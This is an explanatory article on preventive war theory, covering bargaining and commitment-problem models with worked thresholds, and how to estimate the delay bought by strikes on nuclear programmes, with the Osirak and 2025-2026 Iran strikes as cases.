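# Preventive war theory and when hedging makes an attack unnecessary

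## Preventive war, power shifts and the alternatives to attack

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger, when that rival is not about to attack. The state usually expects to win now and fears what will happen once it no longer can. Political scientists call this "better now than later" logic. To the state, a war today looks bad, but a war in ten years, or ten years of giving way to a stronger neighbour, looks worse. Jack Levy writes in *Preventive War* (2011) that historians have found this reasoning behind decisions for war over nearly three thousand years.

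Many declining states have had the same fear but have not attacked. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from building nuclear weapons. Anyone assessing the danger of a preventive attack therefore has to know what pushes a state towards one and what else that state could do about its decline.

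### Prevention and preemption

A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack. *Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, distinguishes preemptive attackers, who want to strike first rather than second, from preventive attackers, who want to fight sooner rather than later. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War, is the usual example of preemption. Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi nuclear reactor at Osirak was preventive, because Israel feared a weapon that Iraq did not yet have.

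Preemption and prevention differ in motive as well as timing. A preemptor would often prefer no war at all but feels it has no choice, whereas a preventer, in Levy's account, wants a war in the short term to avoid a worse one later. A promise not to attack this month might therefore calm a preemptor, but it does little to reassure a preventer, who worries about the rival's strength a decade from now. According to RAND's summary, international law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one.

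Governments therefore have a reason to blur the terms. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for strikes against threats that were not yet imminent, and Israeli officials called their June 2025 war on Iran preemptive although its purpose was to keep Iran from developing a nuclear weapon. Some governments that want a preventive war also try to make the other side move first. German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise before they did, partly to put the blame on it. So neither the official label nor who moved first reliably shows a government's motive.

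Some cases fall between prevention and preemption. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy observed that the less time a state has for corrective measures, the more its position resembles that of a preemptor. He thought the two motives were particularly destabilising together.

### Decline, windows and nuclear forces

A power shift is a change over time in what each side could get by fighting. The declining state stands to lose from the change, and the rising state stands to gain. Decline is relative, so a state with a growing army and economy is still declining if its rival grows faster. Its leaders act on their perception of the trend, which may be wrong.

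A shift in power can provoke an attack even if the rival never overtakes the attacker, if it carries the rival across a military threshold. Levy gives the first nuclear weapon as the clearest example. The threat can also come from more than one country. German commanders in 1914 were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they could no longer win a war against Russia and France together.

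Power also has several parts, which can change separately. In 1904, Japan was watching Russia complete the trans-Siberian railway, expand its fleet in the Far East and fortify Port Arthur. In 1955, a single arms sale from Czechoslovakia to Egypt alarmed Israel. Standard indices of national power, based on measures such as population and industrial output, track slow growth well but miss sudden changes like these. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, may become another source of power shifts. Burdette and Demelash examine this possibility in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

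Analysts often describe power shifts as windows. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state is, or expects to be, unusually open to attack or coercion. A window of opportunity is a period in which a state could attack with an unusually good chance of success. A declining state typically sees its window of opportunity closing and a window of vulnerability ahead.

Stephen Van Evera's *Military Power and the Causes of War*, lecture notes for his course at MIT, describes how windows affect a declining state. Immediate war becomes more attractive to it, and so does aggressive diplomacy that risks war. It has less reason to trust the rising state's promises, because the rising state may break them once it is strong. Theorists call this the commitment problem. A declining state also wants to resolve its disputes before its power wanes, so it cuts negotiations short and gives little warning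 of how far it will go. Van Evera's example is Finland, which misread the Soviet Union's will in 1939. Rising states can also become more aggressive if they come to think that greater power entitles them to a wider sphere of influence.

Van Evera also holds that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality". During the Cold War, for example, some Western analysts believed that a Soviet first strike could, in theory, destroy nearly all American missiles in silos, and that this opened a window for Moscow. Air & Space Forces Magazine objected that the thesis was exclusively Western and that no Soviet authority could be cited to support it. Both real and imagined windows matter to an assessor, because leaders act on the ones they believe exist.

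A window is wider when conquest is easier. Van Evera (1998) illustrates this in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* with arithmetic for surprise attacks that works equally well for slow shifts. Suppose a state has twice as many forces as its rival today but will have half as many as its rival later. If a successful attacker needs three times the defender's forces, neither side can conquer the other at either date, and the reversal changes little. If an attacker needs only one and a half times as many, the state could conquer its rival today and the rival could conquer it later.

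Nuclear weapons can make conquest harder still. A state with a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still do unacceptable damage in return, can make its own destruction ruinous for the attacker even if it falls behind in soldiers, ships and money. It has to fear a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable its nuclear forces before it can use them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes some analysts' worries that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that lets nothing through. Other analysts are less worried.

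### What strengthens the preventive motive

Levy's 1987 article argues that the strength of the preventive motive depends on four expectations: how fast the state is declining, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely it is to win a war now at an acceptable cost. His 2011 restatement keeps these four and explains more of the mechanism.

The speed of a power shift matters for two reasons. Leaders rarely know how large a shift will become, so they use its speed as a guide. A fast shift also leaves them less time to arm, find allies or negotiate a settlement, which makes them more likely to use force.

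The further behind a state expects to fall, the worse waiting looks, because the state would do worse in a later war and have to concede more to avoid one. It also matters whether the state expects the shift in power to last. In the mid-1930s British leaders expected Germany's gain in relative power to be temporary, and Levy calls that expectation the critical factor in their choice of appeasement.

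A stronger rival is dangerous only if it is likely to use its strength. An unresolved territorial dispute or a long rivalry makes a later war look more likely, and the motive for preventive war is strongest when leaders regard that later war as certain. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, said in 1912 that he believed war "to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better". Levy notes that statesmen who call a war inevitable presumably mean that it is very likely. The difference matters because a preventive attack guarantees a war that might otherwise never have happened.

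The last expectation is about how a war fought now would go. Weak states seldom attack stronger rivals for preventive reasons, since they would probably lose; Japan in 1941 is the notable exception. Levy adds that a state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing opponent faces no immediate threat to its position and can wait. The preventive motive should therefore be strongest in a state that can still win but expects to lose that ability. A state considering a limited strike, for example on a weapons programme, would also weigh the target's likely retaliation and the time it would need to rebuild. If the target could rebuild within a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk.

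An attack can harm the attacker politically as well as militarily. RAND points to October 1973, when Israel decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt because the political damage would have outweighed a considerable military advantage. A preventive attack carries the same kind of political risk and has a weaker legal basis than a preemptive one.

The temperament of leaders is harder to predict. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought politicians were unlikely to risk unlimited stakes now for a speculative gain far in the future, and an elected leader can leave the consequences of delay to a successor. Levy counters with psychological evidence that people take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains. A leader who sees only bad options may therefore find the gamble more appealing than Brodie expected.

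War does not follow automatically even when all four expectations are present. Levy treats prevention as a motive that contributes to a decision, and he writes that he can think of no war for which it was a sufficient cause. Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign comes close, because Israeli leaders believed another war with Egypt was coming and had failed to obtain arms from France or the United States to offset the Czech arms sale to Egypt. Levy argues that other conditions may have been just as necessary even in that case, and that calling the whole event a "preventive war" hides them. He still uses the phrase as shorthand for a strategy, or for a war in which this motive was the main cause.

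Some of those other conditions are domestic. Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) argued that leaders of declining authoritarian states have preferred preventive war and that no democracy has ever begun one. Levy considers "never" too strong but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained. A strong motive should therefore raise an assessor's estimate of the danger, but much also depends on whether the state has a tolerable alternative to attack.

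### What a declining state can do instead

Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". The courses open to a declining state that takes the comparison seriously include these:

- It can bargain, settling the dispute now on terms that both sides prefer to war. The difficulty is whether the rising state will keep to those terms later.
- It can concede something outright, to satisfy the rival or to buy time.
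- It can find allies. Levy suspected in 1987 that great powers are reluctant to rest their long-term security on others, because alliances tend to be transient and because they treat the symptoms of a threat and leave its source alone.
- It can arm, or rebuild the economy that pays for arms. Economic renewal is slow and suits a state whose immediate danger is modest.
- It can make its forces survivable by hardening them, dispersing them, hiding them or adding routes by which they could reach their targets.

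Hedging means paying for survivability measures, or similar protection, instead of attacking the source of the feared shift. The last course is therefore hedging in the full sense. Arming is hedging when it buys protection, such as air defences, but not when it buys a larger invasion force. An alliance counts if it puts protection physically in place, such as an ally's air defences on the state's own soil. A promise of help does not count, because another government must still decide to act on it. Bargains and concessions are not hedging because they change what the rival gets but not what it could do by force. Covert sabotage of the rival's programme is not hedging either, because it targets the source of the shift and so counts as a form of attack.

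Van Evera's 1998 article already contains the reasoning behind hedging. He argued that where defence has the advantage, a declining state can still protect itself after its decline, so a preventive war becomes unnecessary. In his account, technology, geography, social structure and diplomacy together determine the balance between offence and defence. Hedging is one state's attempt to create some defensive advantage for itself. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, a current proposal of this type, would have the United States invest in resilience and in ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to restrict the pace of AI progress.

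### The questions in order

To judge which course a declining state will prefer, an assessor can work through five questions.

1. Is the shift large enough to prevent a bargain? If it is small compared with what a war would destroy, both sides can still find terms better than fighting, and the preventive case is weak from the start.
2. What would an attack achieve? It might end the rival's rise or only delay it, and the estimate has to include retaliation and rebuilding.
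3. What would hedging cost, and how does that compare with the cost of attacking? A state can decline to attack even when an attack would work, if safety is cheaper to buy.
4. How uncertain are the answers so far? The first three questions invite single figures for things that nobody knows exactly, such as the speed of the shift. A preference for hedging that holds at one speed may fail at another.
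5. How will the rival respond? It may leave the new protection alone, spend money to defeat it, or mistake it for preparation to attack. This question needs a particular hedge to work on, since a rival that ignores buried shelters may react sharply to new missiles.

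## Testing whether a power shift is large enough to block a bargain

A declining state has little reason to attack if it can reach a settlement that its rival will still honour later. Whether it can depends largely on how far power will shift and how much a war would destroy.

### Why a bargain should beat a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that two sides in a dispute should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting, because both know in advance that they would lose something in a war. He imagines two players who have to divide $100. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives the winner the whole sum. With an even chance of winning, each player can expect $30 from war ($50 minus the $20 cost). Both do better with any split that leaves each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

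An imbalance of power moves this range without closing it. If one player had a 70 percent chance of winning, war would be worth $50 to that player and $10 to the other. Both would then prefer any split that gave the stronger player between $50 and $90. In general, if state A wins with probability p and war costs the two states c_A and c_B, as shares of the stakes, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. The weaker state has to accept less, but it still does better than by fighting.

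The argument requires that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's future and that they can divide what is in dispute. A throne or a holy city seems hard to divide. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), answers that two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

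Fearon traces wars between rational states mainly to two causes. The first is that states may have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to lie about it, so one side may offer too little by mistake. The second is the commitment problem, in which states may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon puts preventive war under the second cause. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, political scientists have analysed it this way for most of two decades.

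The two causes need different remedies. Better intelligence or franker talks can clear up a misunderstanding, but they don't help when a state already understands its rival and expects the bargain to break down. Powell points to Britain in 1939, which moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

### How the bargain breaks down

Suppose that two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a year. A war would destroy a fifth of that yield for good, and the winner would take the remaining 80. If they fought today, the rising state would win with a probability of 0.3. Soon its chance will be 0.7, and it will stay there. The power shift is therefore 0.4. The commitment problem then works like this:

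1. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning today, so it can expect 56 a year from a war (0.7 × 80). It will accept a peaceful settlement only if the settlement is worth at least as much.
2. After the shift, the rising state can expect 56 a year from a war, and it will not settle for less.
3. That leaves at most 44 a year for the declining state.
4. The declining state can foresee all this. It compares 56 with 44 and attacks now.

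A permanent grant of 56 a year to the declining state would suit both sides. The rising state would keep 44, much more than the 24 it could expect from a war today. But once it could take 56 by force, it would have no reason to keep accepting 44, and no court or police force could make it do so. The rising state could offer the whole 100 until the shift is complete, but these temporary payments will not make up for a permanent loss if the declining state cares about the distant future.

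Powell generalises this reasoning to any dispute over a flow of benefits in which each side can use force to secure a share, force destroys part of the flow, and the share that each can secure changes over time. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and declining states could secure by force, B the total value of the flow, and δ the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining fails when

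δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is the growth in what the rising state could get by force from one period to the next. The right side is the surplus the two states save by not fighting. In the example, with δ close to one, what the rising state could expect from war grows by 32 a year, from 24 to 56. Peace saves only 20, because from a war today the rising state could expect 24 and the declining state 56, out of the full 100. The shift is larger than the saving, so no bargain holds. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, and in attacks driven by the advantage of striking first.

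### The test in its simplest form

For a single lasting shift between two states, the condition depends on two numbers. Let the stakes be worth 1, and let p be the rising state's chance of winning a war today, D the amount by which that chance will grow, and d the share of the stakes that a war destroys.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, the rising state will later insist on (p + D)(1 − d), which leaves the declining state at most 1 − (p + D)(1 − d). A patient declining state attacks when the first amount is larger than the second:

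(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + D)(1 − d).

The terms containing p cancel, and what remains is

D(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting before the shift, and the right side is what the war destroys. Dividing both sides by 1 − d gives the threshold that the shift must exceed, d / (1 − d).

| Share of the stakes that war destroys (d) | Shift needed to block a bargain (D) |
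|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 0.11 |
| 0.2 | more than 0.25 |
| 0.3 | more than 0.43 |
| 0.4 | more than 0.67 |
| 0.5 or more | none is large enough |

In the example, d is 0.2, so the shift D must exceed 0.25, and a shift of 0.4 is well above that. If a war would destroy half the stakes or more, D would have to exceed 1, which is impossible because a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

The present balance of power does not appear in the formula, but it still limits how far a state can fall, because a state cannot lose more than its whole chance of winning. If that chance is below 0.25 and a war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, no decline can meet the condition. This agrees with Levy's observation that weak states seldom attack stronger rivals for preventive reasons.

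The cost of war here is relative to the value of the prize. Fearon says the same of his own cost terms, which count as high when two states have little to gain from beating each other, even if neither expects much damage. An assessor therefore has to estimate what leaders think is at stake before estimating d. The same casualties and ruined cities might outweigh the value of a border district but still look bearable to a government that believes its independence is in question.

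States can also make the prize smaller. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds trade barriers to the standard model. A barrier reduces the resources the two states have to divide without slowing the power shift, and this may weaken the declining state's incentive to attack. In the terms used here, a war of a given cost destroys a larger share of a smaller prize. The resulting peace is wasteful because both sides give up trade to keep it.

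### What the threshold leaves out

The formula uses the same d for a war today and a war after the shift. If the rising state could later fight while losing little, it could demand more, and a smaller shift could provoke an attack. The model also assumes that the winner keeps everything and the loser never recovers, so an attack that only delayed a rival's rise would be worth less than the formula suggests. A state may also attack without any power shift, because deterring a rival year after year may take more resources than fighting it. Powell treats this case separately.

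How the two states divide what they save by avoiding war also matters. In Powell's calculation, the declining state makes the offers, so it gives the rising state exactly what that state could get by fighting and keeps the entire saving. Above the threshold, even the best peace the declining state could get is therefore worse for it than war. Below the threshold, a bargain can exist, but the declining state may not get terms that good.

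Suppose the shift in the example were only 0.2, which would give each state an even chance in a later war. Each could expect 40 from fighting that war, and avoiding it would save 20 in total. If the declining state kept the whole saving, it would have 60, more than the 56 it could expect from attacking now. If the two states split the saving evenly, the declining state would have only 50, so it would attack. An even split halves the threshold above which a shift blocks a bargain, from 0.25 to 0.125.

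In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands and takes the whole saving, so almost any lasting shift is enough to make a sufficiently patient declining state attack. A shift above the threshold is therefore a strong warning, but a shift below it is only mildly reassuring until the assessor has considered which side would dictate terms later. The same caution applies when d is 0.5 or more. Some bargain is then always better than war, but the declining state still needs a large enough share of the saving.

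### Fear of a bad peace

The rising state in the example never has to attack. After the shift it can demand more, and the declining state will give way because a later war would bring it only 24 a year. Fearon concludes that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, and may do so without expecting a later attack. Levy thought the preventive motive was strongest when leaders regard a later war as certain. The bargaining argument shows that the motive can be strong even when they think a later war is unlikely, so an assessor should ask both whether the rival would invade and what it could gain by threats.

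Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait, which he reads as an effort to prevent Iraq from gaining great leverage over countries that depended on oil. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to have that leverage, though it would not have invaded the United States.

Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 had a similar element. Without ever attacking Germany or Austria-Hungary, a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders thought would threaten the Austro-Hungarian Empire's stability. Russia might have wished to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack. Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing", since Austria would have had little choice but to accept a bolder policy once Russia was stronger. He does not think this logic alone produced the war. German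 leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, but fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war.

In Fearon's model, a power shift can lead to war even though both states fully understand each other's motives and would like to avoid the losses of war. The rising state raises its demands because its stronger position allows it to. The declining state also cannot commit to fighting later rather than giving way, because both states know it will then prefer a poor settlement to a war it would probably lose. If it could make that commitment, the rising state would gain no leverage from the shift, and the declining state would have no need to attack now.

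### Slow shifts and delayed wars

Powell's condition compares the surplus with the shift in a single period, and he concludes that large, rapid shifts cause war. Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, though the war may come only after some delay. This result connects the bargaining model to power transition theory, an older body of work that emphasises long-term changes in national power.

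The running example illustrates the first point. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning grows from 0.3 to 0.7 over ten years, and it concedes everything during that time. Its chance grows by 0.04 a year, far below the threshold of 0.25. The declining state receives the full 100 a year for ten years, then 44 a year forever. If it gives each year 1 percent less weight than the year before, these payments are worth as much to it as a steady 49 a year. Fighting at the start is worth 56 a year, so it attacks. If it gives each year 5 percent less weight, the same payments are worth about 66 a year, and a bargain is possible.

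A long transition makes a bargain easier because it gives the rising state time to make concessions to the declining one. Those concessions matter less to leaders who give great weight to their country's position decades ahead. For a slow shift, an assessor should therefore apply the threshold to the whole expected change, then ask how much the declining state's leaders would value concessions made along the way.

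A declining state may delay an attack because the shift is still some way off. Suppose the rising state will gain its whole advantage at once in ten years, when it completes a new weapon. Until then the declining state's chance of winning stays at 0.7, so it loses nothing by waiting. It can accept several years of favourable terms and attack shortly before the weapon is ready. Years of peace are therefore weak evidence that the danger has passed when both sides know that a large shift is still coming.

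### Why the rising state does not limit its own growth

A rising state that expects its growth to provoke an attack could limit that growth. In the example, it could stop when its chance of winning reached 0.5, which would keep the shift to 0.2, below the threshold. Even if the declining state kept everything saved by avoiding war, the rising state would have 40 a year, compared with the 24 it could expect from the war that unchecked growth would bring.

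Fearon mentioned this possibility, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, built a formal model around it. He first reproduces the usual result that when two states bargain only over territory, a large enough shift in power leads to war. Then he lets them bargain over the sources of their power as well. War never occurs in that version, however large or fast the expected shift. Giving up weapons now limits what the rising state can demand later, which makes its promise credible. If a power shift does lead to war, something must have made bargaining over power impossible or not worthwhile.

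States have sometimes bargained in this way. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul held the French navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the First World War Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had announced that it would build one "second to none". The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and required the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux also cites the European Coal and Steel Community, which France and West Germany founded with their neighbours in 1951. It put two industries essential to war under a joint authority. The authority could not enforce its decisions by force, but its monitoring would have given early warning of rearmament, and Germany's economy could still grow.

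These cases show that such bargains are possible, though nobody can be sure that war would have followed without them. Chadefaux suspects that restraint is more common than the visible cases suggest, because states often hold back quietly when they expect others to react. That is plausible but hard to test, because the evidence would be weapons that states chose not to build.

He also explains why such bargaining can fail. Some sources of power, such as knowledge, morale and military experience, are almost impossible to give away. He considers this less serious than it looks, because they produce little military strength without material resources, which a state can reduce. A harder problem is that some capabilities come in large steps. A state's first nuclear weapon, for example, cannot be divided, so the state may have to choose between a concession too small to satisfy its rival and one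 so large that it becomes the vulnerable side.

A rising state may also value growth for its own sake, since wealth pays for a better life as well as an army. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economy merely to reassure its neighbours. A rising state is least willing to make such a sacrifice when it cares less about the future than its rival does, because it has to give something up now for peace later. He suggests that autocracies may be more patient than democracies, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. Schweller also expected preventive war from declining authoritarian states, though for different reasons. Chadefaux concedes that he cannot test his version without a way to measure patience.

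A state that agrees to disarm to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others, and it may prefer fighting the first neighbour to becoming more vulnerable to the rest. Such a bargain can also provoke opposition at home. In 1930, an assassin tried to kill Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a naval agreement that the army and many right-wing politicians regarded as a betrayal. Even a leader who overcomes this opposition cannot guarantee that a successor will keep to the agreed limits.

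A rising state that will not give up power might instead try to show that it would use its power with restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this with games in which a state may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it impose its will on its rivals. A rival must decide whether to start a preventive conflict without knowing whether the state is restrained or aggressive. In some of the games, no signal can separate the two types, because an aggressive state would copy any gesture of restraint that was enough to prevent an attack.

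A binding commitment by the state can still keep the peace, but only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the advantage. Both types of state then hold back, so the rival does not need to know which one it faces. As the expected advantage grows, the penalty must grow too, and it becomes harder to find anyone who could still impose it.

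## Estimating what an attack would achieve

The test for a bargain treats war as final, but declining states often consider a smaller attack on the programme or industry behind the rival's growth. Such an attack usually only delays that growth. It can destroy buildings and machines, but a rival that keeps its knowledge and its motive can start again. Political scientists who study attacks on nuclear programmes define them by the attacker's intention to delay a country's first bomb. An assessor therefore has to estimate how long an attack would delay the rival and what the attacker would lose by carrying it out.

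### The quantities

- The chance of success is the probability that the attack disables the part of the programme that is hardest to replace. Bombs can hit every known target and still miss that part if the attacker does not know where it is.
- The length of the delay runs from the date on which the rival would otherwise have finished. A rival that was not working towards a weapon has no schedule to set back.
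- Retaliation has both a likelihood and a cost. The cost includes economic and political damage as well as military losses.
- The rival may react by rebuilding faster or in secret. It may also decide to build a weapon that it had previously kept only as an option.
- The attacker may have to strike again each time the rival recovers, and later strikes may achieve less.

In the running example, the shift would raise what the rising state could get by war from 24 to 56 a year, out of a total of 100. If the declining state makes the offers, it keeps 76 a year before the shift and 44 afterwards, so each year of delay is worth 32 to it. A larger shift would make each year of delay worth more.

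Suppose the declining state can strike the programme behind the shift. The strike has a 0.6 chance of success and would then buy two years. It costs 10 to carry out, and there is an even chance of retaliation that would do 40 worth of damage. The expected delay is 1.2 years, worth about 38, and the expected cost is 30. The strike is just worth making. In general, the net gain is

v(sL − qA) − (k + rR).

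Here v is the value of a year's delay, s the chance of success and L the delay if the strike succeeds. The rival reacts with probability q by speeding up, which brings the shift forward by A years. The strike itself costs k, and retaliation has probability r and cost R. Small changes in these figures reverse the answer:

| Assumption | Expected delay (years) | Value of delay | Expected cost | Net gain |
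|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.2 | 38 | 30 | 8 |
| Success buys one year, not two | 0.6 | 19 | 30 | −11 |
| One chance in four that the rival speeds up by two years | 0.7 | 22 | 30 | −8 |
| Retaliation is certain | 1.2 | 38 | 50 | −12 |

Delaying the shift for ten years would take about eight such strikes and cost roughly 250, while the delay would be worth 320. That assumes the eighth strike works as well as the first, which is unlikely against a rival that has had years to move its facilities underground. A single delay can still be worth a lot if something useful happens before it ends, such as a change in the rival's government or the declining state finishing measures that protect it from a stronger rival.

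### When states attack nuclear programmes

Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied every case they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack when they believed that the other country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. Contrary to earlier arguments, the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they see the threat as grave enough.

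An attack may therefore still happen even if an assessor calculates that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, because leaders may give much more weight to the threat than to those drawbacks. The study is weaker evidence about attacks on a great power, since none of the targets had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The International Security policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* rejects the claim that air strikes on nuclear facilities always achieve their aims. A limited attack may halt a programme temporarily, but it can also drive the programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. The danger is greater when the target already has advanced nuclear capabilities.

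### The dispute over Osirak

Israeli aircraft wrecked Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and many people credit the raid with keeping Iraq from having a nuclear weapon by the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts this because the reactor was poorly equipped to produce plutonium for a weapon, outsiders would probably have noticed an attempt to do so, and the raid may have made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb.

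In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer drew on several new Iraqi sources and found that the attack on Osirak set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. She concludes that a preventive attack can increase the long-term risk that the target will build a bomb.

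The disagreement depends on what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. If Saddam would have ordered a bomb in the 1980s anyway, the raid closed off the easier route and perhaps delayed him by several years. If he would have kept the reactor as an option and never used it, the raid created the danger it was meant to prevent. Iraqi sources can show what he ordered after June 1981, but they are weaker evidence of what he would have ordered without the raid. Nobody doubts that the bombs hit the reactor, but the dispute over whether L or A was larger in the formula has lasted for decades.

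Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, recounts that Israel struck again in 2007, destroying a reactor in Syria that North Korea had built. A country that depends on a foreign supplier for a single large plant will usually find it harder to start again than one that can build its own machines, as Iran could.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities during a 12-day campaign in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. President Trump said the facilities were "completely and totally obliterated", but American officials disagreed about how far the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program. Croucher (2026) traces the dispute in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*. Three days after Trump's statement, an assessment leaked from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which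 thought Iran had lost only a few months. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, spoke of years and Trump of decades, and the Pentagon's spokesman then settled on one to two years.

The most useful figures compare the same measure before and after an attack. Before the June strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could produce enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in about three to six months. Afterwards they put the time at about nine months to a year, according to sources quoted in the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. By these estimates, the strikes added between three and nine months to the time Iran would need.

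These figures describe how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, not when it will have one. The added months delay nothing if Iran never makes that decision, but if it does, they give other governments a little longer to notice and respond.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second and much larger war, partly to stop Iran from developing a bomb. In early May, the intelligence estimate of how long Iran would need to build one was still nine months to a year. One reason is that American attacks had concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leadership and arms industry, although Israel had hit several nuclear facilities. Analysts cited in the Miami Herald article, a Reuters report, say it may also be because few major nuclear targets remained after June 2025 that an attacker could readily and safely destroy. A second attack can thus be much larger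 than the first and still add little delay.

What survived the strikes on Iran matters more than what they destroyed. Before the first strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent that weapons usually require. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, considers this enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, believes that Iran still has all of its nuclear material, probably in underground sites too deep for American munitions. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that US agencies believe Iranian personnel can still reach the part of the stock held at Isfahan through a narrow access point.

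The strikes also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed facilities since June 2025, and the uranium stockpile remains unaccounted for, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). An attacker that loses sight of the programme finds it harder to tell how long it has delayed the programme and what to strike next.

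Iran may be working at other sites instead of rebuilding the damaged ones. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in late October 2026 that his agency had seen no repair or reconstruction at the damaged facilities (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). But Bermudez found more building work in 2026 than in any earlier year at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near the Natanz enrichment complex (*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, 2026). Israel and the United States believe that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there after the June strikes, according to Croucher, and in November Trump was considering an attack on it.

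Iran's leaders may also want a bomb more than they did before. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, citing the New York Times, reports that US intelligence agencies consider the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, more interested in one than his father was. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reports that Western officials rate the risk of a covert weapons effort higher than before the first strikes. Both accounts rely on officials' judgements about secret intentions, so they are weaker evidence than a satellite image, but they fit the pattern Braut-Hegghammer described in Iraq.

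The attackers may have gained more than the intelligence estimate reflects. Israel killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and the former UN inspector David Albright thinks this has made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he said. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that Iran's nuclear sites are exposed if it tries to rush to a weapon, because its air defences have been destroyed. In the formula, he is claiming that the first attack raised the next one's chance of success or lowered its cost.

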